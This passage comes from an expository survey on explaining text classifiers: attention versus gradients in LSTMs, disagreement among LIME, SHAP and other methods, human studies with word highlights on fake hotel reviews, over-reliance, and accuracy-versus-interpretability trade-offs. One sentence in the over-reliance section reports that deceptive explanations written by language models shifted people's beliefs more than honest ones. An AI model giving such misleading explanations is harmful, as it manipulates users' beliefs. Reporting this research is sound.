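| Newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News articles | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes on anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 69 percent of word pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The much higher values for the simpler network suggest that the LSTM causes the low agreement, since its hidden states mix words before attention weighs them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that unimportant words may add noise to tau. Attention could still agree with the other measures about the top few words.

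In their second experiment, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without changing the output by more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and often got close to its maximum of 0.69. An exception was hospital notes that the LSTM labelled as diabetic, where a few words are strong evidence and moving the attention changed the output.

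In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test, which was whether its weights identify the hidden states that matter to the output, whatever words those states represent. Their main networks used GRUs, which are closely related to LSTMs, and combined the sentences of a text with attention. They removed the sentence with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the result with removing a random sentence. Across four datasets, neither removal changed the label in 84 to 90 percent of texts. When only one removal changed the label, it was usually that of the top sentence. On questions from Yahoo Answers, for example, the label changed only when the top sentence was removed in 8.7 percent of cases, and only when the random one was removed in 1.3 percent.

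They then removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. For every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the texts where the gradient order changed the label sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Models without such mixing needed far fewer removals, and for them attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. So attention weights carry some information about importance, but they rank items poorly in recurrent networks.

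*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, objects mainly to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace altered the weights of a trained network separately for each text, which produced weights the network would never have computed itself. The average film review has 179 words, so it is not surprising that many combinations of weights give the same output. The first explanation is also not false just because another one exists.

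Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second LSTM to reproduce the first one's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible. They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the LSTM, by handing them to a network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores:

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
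|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, first LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, second LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

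Giving every word equal attention weight only slightly reduced the LSTM's performance on film sentences, and reduced it even less on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the news datasets because attention cannot explain much about a network that barely needs it. On the other tasks, the word-by-word network performed better with the first LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter.

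But this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. On film reviews, the second LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905 and gave almost the same outputs as the first, although its attention weights diverged from the first LSTM's by an average of 0.615. Those weights were nearly useless for picking out words, since the word-by-word network's score fell to 0.700 when it used them. The second LSTM's hidden states must have carried the information that the weights missed. Ordinary attention may therefore mark informative words and still explain poorly how an LSTM reached its decision.

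The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with other measures convincing. They accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, which need not be unique.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes attempts to repair attention, for example by making it sparser, and cites researchers who ask why attention needs to be faithful when other importance measures exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites an overview that argues the answer depends on the task. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights in transformers as correlations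 that suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by disabling parts of the network.

In Lai and colleagues' comparison, a low overlap between the LSTM's attention and the SVM's weights is therefore weak evidence that the two models use different words. The LIME and SHAP results are better evidence because these methods score every model in a similar way, and the SVM and XGBoost still agreed more with each other than with the deep models.

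### What disagreement proves

A reliable method can give different explanations for two models because the models may rely on different features. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. Explanations for models of the same type, such as two tree-based ones, agreed strongly on the important features, while explanations for models of different types often differed. Choosing the LSTM over the SVM can therefore change the explanation for a decision without changing the decision.

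If two methods rank words differently for the same model, they can both be right only if they measure different things. Methods often do measure different things, as occlusion and the linear surrogate did when they gave opposite signs to "good" in "not good".

Users usually treat such differences as a problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about the top features, their order and their direction, but 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite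 method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose checking the following before concluding that two methods really disagree:

- whether both explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or parts of words
- whether both represent a missing word in the same way and compare the text with the same baseline
- how far each result is from the result with much more computation

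The LIME and SHAP explanations of the LSTM would probably fail this check. LIME deleted words and fitted a surrogate model to 1,000 versions of the review, while the researchers' version of SHAP used gradients. The low overlap between the two explanations does not show that either method was wrong about the LSTM.

Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. That seems slightly too strong. For a linear classifier on word counts, occlusion, LIME with enough samples, gradient × input and Shapley values with an empty text as the baseline all give each word its weight times its count. If these four methods clearly disagree about an LSTM for reasons other than noise, the LSTM cannot simply be adding up a separate contribution from each word. The disagreement is therefore partly evidence about the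 model, although it doesn't show which ranking to use.

### Disagreement in newer studies

The problem persists with transformers. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Those who used other methods did so mostly to get different types of explanation or to compare results.

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared four explanation methods on transformers that classify abusive posts in English and in a mix of Hindi and English. Attention and gradient × input agreed most, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.45. LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. The researchers attribute this to LIME scoring whole words, while the other methods score parts of words. But they limited LIME to 128 samples,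 so noise could also explain much of the result.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on texts with random labels. The texts were sequences of 20 items, such as commas and full stops in random order, so no position should have mattered more than any other. Yet the plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions. On ModernBERT, the positions it ranked highest in the comma sequences had a distance of 0.66 from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for LIME.

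They also tested a task that the models could learn, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences and was used in all six sentence orders, so the strongest evidence should have appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially for texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias overall, though not with every explanation method, and some included punctuation and determiners as well as causal verbs.

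Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that when explanations conflict, the outlier is more likely to be unreliable. In all six combinations of random dataset and model, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose was also the most biased. But if most methods are close to an even spread, the method furthest from that spread will also be far from the others. On a real task, the majority could share an error, as LIME and occlusion may when an LSTM reacts badly to broken sentences.

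## Human judges of deceptive reviews: whether word highlights help

People usually see the important words as highlights in the text, whichever method picks them. Several experiments have tested whether such highlights help. They often use the hotel reviews, because unaided readers do barely better than chance at identifying the deceptive ones.

The experiments give people three tasks: predicting the SVM's label, deciding whether a review is really fake, and finding faults in the SVM. For example, a linear SVM labels a review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" deceptive, partly because of the word "Chicago", a clue that may not work for hotels in New York. Success at one task does not imply success at the others. If the SVM is 86 percent accurate, someone who predicts its labels perfectly and copies them will still misjudge about one review in seven. Someone who has learned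 that "Chicago" means "fake" will do well on more reviews from the same collection without noticing that the clue may not work elsewhere.

### Deciding whether a review is fake

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with different kinds of help. They trained a linear SVM on 80 percent of 1,600 positive and negative reviews, and it correctly labelled 87 percent of the 320 kept for testing. There were nine groups of 80 workers. Each worker practised on three reviews, then judged 20, with a bonus for every correct answer.

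The highlights marked the ten words in a review with the largest weights. They did not show the direction of the weights, because that could have revealed the SVM's label. In one version all ten words had the same colour, and in another the words with larger weights were darker. Some workers instead saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

| Help | Human accuracy |
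|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% |
| Highlights in one colour | 55.9% |
| Highlights shaded by weight | 57.6% |
| The SVM's label | 61.9% |
| Label and randomly chosen highlights | 69.3% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the SVM is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights alone raised accuracy by five to seven points, a statistically significant but small gain. Even that gain may have come from the practice reviews. One was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's".

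No group came close to the SVM's accuracy. Workers who saw its label would have done best to ignore the review and copy the label every time. They would have scored 87 percent on average that way.

### Agreement with right and wrong labels

Adding shaded highlights to the label raised accuracy by 10.6 points. This looks like evidence that the highlights helped people judge the reviews, but Lai and Tan also recorded how often workers agreed with the SVM when it was right and when it was wrong:

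| Help | Agreed with right labels | Agreed with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and shaded highlights | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and accuracy statement | 81.1% | 69.8% |

With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer. If people accept a share $r$ of the right labels and a share $q$ of the wrong ones, their accuracy is therefore

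$$0.87\,r + 0.13\,(1 - q)$$

The shaded highlights raised $r$ by 14.3 points and $q$ by 14.1 points. The increase in $r$ added 12.4 points to accuracy and the increase in $q$ subtracted 1.8, for a net gain of 10.6 points. The highlights made people agree with the SVM more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the SVM was usually right. With a classifier that was right half the time, the same changes in behaviour would barely have raised accuracy.

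The figures for wrong labels are less certain because they come from only about 42 reviews, each judged by five workers per group. Lai and Tan note that all five groups agreed with right labels more often than with wrong ones, which suggests some ability to spot mistakes. But the difference was statistically significant only with the accuracy statement and with random highlights.

Random highlights raised overall agreement with the SVM from 64.4 to 73.4 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for real ones. Nearly two thirds of the increase from real highlights therefore required no information about the SVM. Stating the SVM's accuracy also raised agreement, even when the figure was false and low. Workers who read that the SVM was about 50 percent accurate agreed with it 74.5 percent of the time, ten points more than workers who saw no figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times"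 reduced agreement to 66.8 percent.

### Highlights from an SVM and from BERT

Lai and Tan suspected that people needed to learn what the highlights meant. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this with tutorials in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, running three experiments with 480 workers each. They also coloured words red if they suggested a deceptive review and green if they suggested a genuine one.

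In one experiment, workers completed a tutorial based on the SVM, then judged reviews without any help with about 60 percent accuracy. Only two of the five tutorials did significantly better than no training: a list of guidelines from research papers, and ten randomly chosen reviews with highlights. Submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues' method for choosing informative examples, was no better than random choice. About 90 percent of workers found a combination of guidelines and selected examples useful, although its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

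When workers had help after the tutorial, highlights that didn't show which label a word supported made no significant difference. Red and green highlights, which did show this, raised accuracy from about 60 to about 70 percent. Adding the SVM's label, the guidelines or an accuracy statement brought no further significant gain. Lai and colleagues find this encouraging because people can do well while keeping more control over the decision. They may be too optimistic, since the colours nearly reveal the SVM's label, and a worker who counts them is largely copying the SVM. In the review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", for example, seven of the ten highlighted words are red.

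The remaining experiment compared highlights from the SVM with highlights from BERT. Workers saw the ten highlighted words but no predicted label. Slides for the study, also titled *Why is Chicago deceptive?*, give the exact human accuracies:

| Source of the highlights | Accuracy of the classifier | Human accuracy, no tutorial | Human accuracy, with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 86.3% | 64.1% | 72.8% |
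| LIME on BERT | 90.9% | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT's attention | 90.9% | 54.1% | 58.2% |

BERT was 4.6 points more accurate than the simpler SVM, but after a tutorial people did 7.9 points better with the SVM's highlights than with LIME's highlights for BERT. The differences between all three sources of highlights were statistically significant.

One likely reason is that the SVM has a single weight for each word. If "Chicago" is red in the tutorial, it is red in every later review where it is highlighted, so people can learn its color once. BERT's score for a word can change from one review to the next.

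But the experiment changed the explanation method along with the model. The SVM's highlights came from its exact weights, while BERT's came either from LIME's noisy estimates or from attention, which doesn't show which class a word supports and so can't be used to colour the highlights by class. Showing another group LIME's explanations of the SVM would have revealed how much of the gap was due to the method. Without that comparison, the result favours exact and consistent word weights over these two ways of explaining BERT, but it does not establish that people can learn less from deep models in general.

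The deep model in these experiments was BERT, not an LSTM, so the result applies to LSTMs only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable in one respect, because an LSTM, like BERT, has no fixed word weights. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, the LSTM's important words also varied more between texts than the SVM's did. The size of the gap could still be quite different for an LSTM.

Even the SVM's highlights puzzled people. Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students who had worked through the SVM tutorials. All 12 who had seen example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine, and seven memorised words or matched patterns.

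### Predicting the classifier's label

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowd workers to guess the label a classifier had assigned to a text, rather than the true label. The workers saw a film review or a post from the atheism and Christianity newsgroups, with 10 or 20 words highlighted. The classifier was a feed-forward network, which lacks an LSTM's memory.

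Nguyen included many texts that the network had labelled wrongly, because people can often guess a correct label just by reading the text. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed the network's label correctly 65 percent of the time when it had labelled a positive film review positive, but only 36 percent of the time when it had labelled one negative. Highlighting the words whose removal most reduced the network's confidence raised these figures to 93 and 78 percent.

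Nguyen also measured what share of a text's words had to be removed, in order of importance, before the network changed its label. A smaller share means the method found words the network depended on more.

| Method | Newsgroups: words deleted | Newsgroups: correct guesses | Films: words deleted | Films: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 88.8% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 52.2% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 53.3% | 74.0% | 19.7% | 79.8% |
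| LIME, 5,000 samples | 25.9% | 76.1% | 6.6% | 85.1% |
| Removing one word at a time | 26.6% | 74.4% | 6.4% | 86.8% |
| Gradient | 22.3% | 79.0% | 6.4% | 85.1% |

Random highlights came last on both measures, but the results for the real methods matched less closely. On the newsgroups, LIME with 500 samples required twice as many deletions as LIME with 5,000, yet people guessed almost as well with 500 samples as with 5,000.

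Agreement was even weaker for individual explanations. Nguyen correlated the share of workers who guessed correctly with the average fall in the network's confidence as the top ten words were removed. On film reviews, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on whether the network was right and which label it gave. Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, but the lower ones are weak. For atheism posts that the network labelled correctly, the correlation was −0.16, so people did slightly worse with explanations that scored higher on the deletion test.

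For example, the network confidently labelled an email from the atheism group as Christian because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a few of these words changed the label, so the explanation was faithful. The workers did not know that such words were more common in the Christianity group, and they guessed "atheism" from the email's content. For the same reason, when "quentin" and "clint" were highlighted in a film review, most workers did not realise that the network associated these names with praise.

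Nguyen's workers could look at the highlights while guessing. If the highlighted words in a film review are "funniest" and "hilarious", the label is obvious even to someone who has learned nothing about the network. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore removed the highlights before testing what people had learned. They had 173 Mechanical Turk workers study either a logistic regression or BERT, both trained on the hotel reviews. For each of 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, the workers guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not change the experience described. They saw highlights only while editing training reviews.

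Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped the workers who studied BERT much, so Arora and colleagues also tried a linear model that imitates it. They used BERT to label about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained the linear model to reproduce those labels. It matched 88.2 percent of them. Some workers saw highlights based on the linear model's weights. Others saw the highlights and a list of the model's 20 strongest words for each label.

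| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, test reviews (points) | Labels changed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression: its weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT: none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT: weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
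| BERT: the same weights and the word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, even for logistic regression, whose weights explain it exactly. Evidently, people can see a linear classifier's weights on 20 reviews and still be unable to add up the evidence in a new one.

Editing is easier because it requires knowing only a few influential words. Workers who had seen the logistic regression's weights lowered its confidence by three points more than those who had not. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but the 95 percent interval in their regression runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. The evidence is much stronger for the linear imitation of BERT with its word list, where the estimated gain was 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9.

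In the LIME group, 67 percent of the first word substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, so inattention to the highlights does not explain LIME's poor result. Those edits achieved less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

One could try the same approach on an LSTM, because training an imitation requires only the model's outputs. It would probably work best on tasks like this one, where most of the evidence is in single words. A linear imitation of an LSTM that classifies film reviews would lose whatever the LSTM had learned about phrases such as "not good".

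### Finding the classifier's faults

The newsgroups experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is still the best evidence from human studies that highlights expose faults. In it, LIME helped workers choose the better of two classifiers and remove misleading words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) also argue for testing each purpose of an explanation separately. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, they compared nine methods on a convolutional network, with separate tasks for revealing the model's behaviour, justifying its predictions and helping people investigate uncertain ones.

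The accuracy results for hotel reviews provide little evidence about whether people can find a classifier's faults, and workers may even have scored higher by overlooking them. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so a worker who memorised "Chicago is deceptive" scored higher. That rule could fail on a review of a New York hotel, where a real guest might mention Chicago as a specific comparison. People reached 72.8 percent accuracy with the SVM's help, but part of that may also reflect the different sources of the fake and genuine reviews. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people might be more useful for correcting a classifier on reviews unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

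The editing experiment provides some indirect evidence. If replacing "My husband and I" with "We" changes the label, the classifier depends on something that has little to do with honesty. Workers who saw the word list from the linear imitation of BERT changed BERT's label in almost a third of the test reviews, so such lists seem a promising way to find weaknesses. But Arora and colleagues did not ask the workers whether they thought the classifier was faulty, and a person can exploit a weakness without recognising it.

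### Over-reliance in newer studies

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or letting the system make a decision when that is inappropriate. Recent research mostly concerns written explanations from language models, but the pattern resembles what happened with the SVM's highlights. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources instead encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

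In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who labelled texts with the help of a language model agreed more with its labels, and with each other, when they saw its explanations. The higher agreement between annotators, usually treated as a sign of good labels, may only mean that they were following the same model. The paper suggests that checking a written explanation often takes more effort than people think it is worth. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance, and that people need a reason to engage with them, such as an external benefit or an interface that forces them to think.

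People can also rely on a classifier too little. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study in which people distrusted an AI system more when it was more certain that someone was lying, which made the final judgements less accurate. Similarly, the workers who saw only the SVM's label rejected about a third of its correct labels. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of highlights and written explanations for judging tutors' feedback, notes that people with AI help often do better than people alone but no better than the AI. In such cases, people would be more accurate if they agreed with the AI more often, so higher accuracy with an explanation is weak evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

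People judging whether reviews are fake seem to want more than highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of participants rated word highlighting negatively, although a few thought it could save time. Some asked for a note beside each highlight explaining why the word mattered. They treated an explanation as an account of both the review and the AI's reasoning. The two differ for the SVM, because the word "Chicago" affects its label but may have little to do with whether the writer is lying.

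A written reason for a highlight could hide that difference. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A note saying that liars name the city because they cannot remember the room would make the highlight on "Chicago" more convincing, whether or not it was true.

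## Star ratings and medical devices: accuracy gained and the cost of explanation

A classifier that is harder to explain may still be worth using if it makes fewer mistakes. On the tasks researchers have measured, an LSTM is usually one to four percentage points more accurate than a linear classifier. But the user loses the linear classifier's printable list of weights, and some of the methods that replace it run the network thousands of times to explain a single review.

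### How much accuracy an LSTM adds

Murdoch and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the reviews they used to test contextual decomposition. On film-review sentences, the LSTM was right 87.2 percent of the time and logistic regression 83.2 percent, so the LSTM made 24 percent fewer errors. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM had an error rate of 4.6 percent and logistic regression 5.7 percent. The LSTM therefore made 19 percent fewer errors, a difference of about 420 reviews in a test set of 38,000. The gap may have been smaller on Yelp because the logistic regression there also counted word sequences and had 560,000 training reviews, enough to learn a separate weight for many phrases like "not bad". The researchers did little tuning, so both models could probably do better.

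The accuracies in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* show a similar gap for an LSTM with attention:

| Model | Yelp | Film sentences | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (L2 penalty) | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| BERT | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

The LSTM leads the SVM by about two points on each task. The hotel test set contained 240 of the 1,200 reviews collected, so two points is about five reviews, and chance could easily explain the lead. On the film sentences, BERT beats the LSTM by a much larger margin of nearly ten points.

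Part of an LSTM's advantage can come from its word vectors and have nothing to do with reading words in order. Gao and colleagues list results for an LSTM with and without GloVe, a set of ready-made embeddings computed from which words occur together in a large body of text:

| Model | AG News | New York Times | DBpedia | Reuters, 8 topics | Reuters, 52 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 89.6% | 88.2% | 97.4% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
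| LSTM | 86.1% | 87.7% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 85.5% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 92.1% | 89.5% | 98.7% | 96.1% | 90.5% |
| BERT-large | 95.7% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 94.3% |

Without GloVe, the LSTM scored below the TF-IDF model on four of the five datasets, though the margin was negligible on one. With GloVe, it scored higher on all five, by 1.3 to 3.5 points. These are topic-classification tasks, in which a word like "Olympic" means much the same wherever it appears. Murdoch and colleagues describe a linear model that also starts from GloVe vectors but adds them up, so each word makes a fixed contribution. Their LSTM's four-point lead over this model on film sentences is therefore better evidence that word order and context help.

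### Star ratings and a score for interpretability

A 2025 study tried to measure accuracy and interpretability together. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-star reviews, so guessing would score 20 percent. These are the accuracies with TF-IDF features, except that VADER, a fixed dictionary of sentiment words and rules, and BERT read the text directly:

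| Model | Phones | Office products | Automotive | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 28.8% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| Logistic regression | 48.1% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Feed-forward network | 48.8% | 54.6% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| BERT | 53.8% | 55.8% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating added | 53.7% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

The feed-forward network beat logistic regression by an average of only 0.3 points. Both models received the same TF-IDF values, which contain no word order, so the network could not learn from it. The study did not include an LSTM, and this result is weak evidence of how one would have done.

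BERT beat logistic regression by two to six points. But the researchers used a version already trained to rate product reviews, while the other trained models learned only from the study's own data. Some of BERT's lead may come from those extra labelled reviews. Accuracy also treats all errors alike, so predicting four stars for a five-star review counts as much as predicting one star. When the researchers examined the errors of several classifiers on office products, most were off by a single star.

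To compare interpretability, Atrey and colleagues asked 20 experts to rank each type of model from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. The score combines the average rankings $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ with the number of parameters $P$, each divided by the highest value of any model, which is always BERT's:

$$\text{IS} = 0.2\left(\frac{R_1}{4.60} + \frac{R_2}{4.40} + \frac{R_3}{4.50}\right) + 0.4\,\frac{P}{183.7 \text{ million}}$$

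A higher score means a model that is harder to interpret. Splitting the score into its two parts gives:

| Model | Part from experts | Part from parameters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |
| SVM | 0.42 | below 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The published scores are slightly higher than the formula gives, but the larger problem is that the parameter term is practically zero for every model except BERT. The experts considered the feed-forward network almost as hard to interpret as BERT, and nearly all of the gap between their scores comes from giving parameters a weight of 0.4 and counting them on a linear scale. Using logarithms of the parameter counts would raise the network's value for this term from 0.0001 to 0.23.

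The parameter counts look wrong. The published table lists three parameters for logistic regression, but a five-class version on TF-IDF features needs a weight for every word and class, or about 25,000 for a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The table lists 67,845 for the feed-forward network, which is exactly the count for its layer sizes (512, 128 and 5) if it receives two input numbers. With 5,000 TF-IDF values as input, it would need about 2.6 million. Correcting the counts would barely change the scores, so this term measures very little.

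The researchers then add a score for the way each system represents text: 0.25 for word counts, 0.50 for TF-IDF and 0.75 for Word2Vec embeddings. They based these numbers on common perceptions in the field. Moving from counts to TF-IDF adds 0.25, which is more than the whole score of logistic regression, although each word still has a single weight. A feed-forward network on TF-IDF gets 1.07 in total, so by this measure it is harder to interpret than BERT.

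Nobody in the study explained a prediction or tested whether a reader understood one. The score combines experts' impressions of types of model, using arbitrary weights. The accuracies are more useful. They suggest that, on this task, a small neural network that ignores word order is not worth the loss of readable weights.

### Classifying medical devices

Regulators sort medical devices into risk classes, which determine how much evidence a manufacturer must provide. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, trained classifiers on 42,000 device descriptions from China's national registry, which labels devices Class I (low risk), II or III (high risk). They also tested language models, without further training, on a sample of 1,000 descriptions. Some of their results follow. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common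 ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Time (seconds) | Main explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 0.62 | 0.021 | Coefficients, anchors |
| SVM | 84% | 0.67 | 82.87 | LIME |
| XGBoost | 86% | 0.69 | 0.051 | TreeSHAP |
| Convolutional network | 88.3% | 0.68 | 0.003 | Integrated gradients |
| Recurrent network | 73.8% | 0.49 | 0.003 | Integrated gradients |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 45.9% | 0.25 | 3.99 | LIME, written reasons |

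Han and colleagues describe an LSTM with 128 units but give no results for it. The recurrent network in the table is a separate model.

They list the SVM among the black boxes because theirs has an RBF kernel, like the newsgroups SVM that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME. For a description of a bone screw, their SVM gave Class III a probability of 0.57 and Class II 0.41. In LIME's explanation, "screw" was evidence for Class III and "fixing" was evidence for Class II. The kernel makes LIME necessary here, and a linear SVM on word features could be explained without it.

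However, even a linear model would have had no word weights in the accuracy tests. According to the description of the training, the traditional classifiers received 768 numbers that BERT had computed from each text, so the coefficients of logistic regression apply to those unnamed numbers. Han and colleagues recognize this problem in XGBoost, where TreeSHAP scores entries of the BERT vector instead of words, but they still rate logistic regression as readable. They explained logistic regression with anchors, words whose presence almost guarantees a prediction. In their results, "version" predicted Class II with 98.7 percent precision and covered about half of the cases.

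The claim that the convolutional network was the most accurate is doubtful. Overall accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, weighted by class size, so it cannot be higher than the highest recall. This network's recalls were 0.39, 0.75 and 0.83, which are too low for an accuracy of 88.3 percent unless the figures come from different tests. XGBoost's accuracy of 86 percent is consistent with its recalls, although the paper's text gives about 84 percent elsewhere.

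The recurrent network's poor result is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the networks' input in two different ways. According to one passage, they read the sequence of word vectors that BERT produces, but according to another, they read the 768 entries of a single vector, one at a time. If the second description is correct, the recurrent network had to learn patterns from a sequence whose order has no meaning.

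The running times also need caution. Han and colleagues measured them on 1,000 devices, but they describe DeepSeek's 3.99 seconds as the time for one. The convolutional network's reported time is shorter than logistic regression's, even though its first layer alone does over 100 times as much arithmetic, so those two times may not cover the same number of devices either. The times for the traditional classifiers cannot plausibly include running BERT to produce the inputs. The SVM's long running time is easier to explain, because an SVM with an RBF kernel compares each new text with many stored training texts.

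Han and colleagues also rated each model's interpretability from one to five stars. XGBoost got one star, logistic regression and the SVM got three, and the language models got five because they write their reasons in ordinary language. Atrey and colleagues would put the language models at the bottom of the scale. The five-star rating seems to be based on how plausible the explanations sound. In one example, a language model placed a Class III device in Class II and gave a well-written justification. The expert panel that discussed the study's results consisted of GPT-4 agents playing roles such as a regulatory specialist and a start-up's chief executive, so it provides no independent check.

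They make a reasonable general recommendation to use fast models to screen large numbers of devices, readable models for legal audits, and human reviewers for high-risk products. But accuracy alone would be a poor way to choose among the models. All of them recognised low-risk devices poorly, with F1 scores for Class I between 0.03 and 0.50. Classifying such a device too high burdens its manufacturer with unnecessary review, but patients could be harmed if a Class III device is put in too low a class.

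### The computing cost of one explanation

The average Yelp review in the experiments by Murdoch and colleagues has 160 words. An LSTM classifies it in 160 steps, one per word. The table shows how many steps different explanations of that one prediction require, counting a backward pass as another 160:

| Explanation | Runs of the LSTM | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | none | none |
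| Relevance propagation, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 320 |
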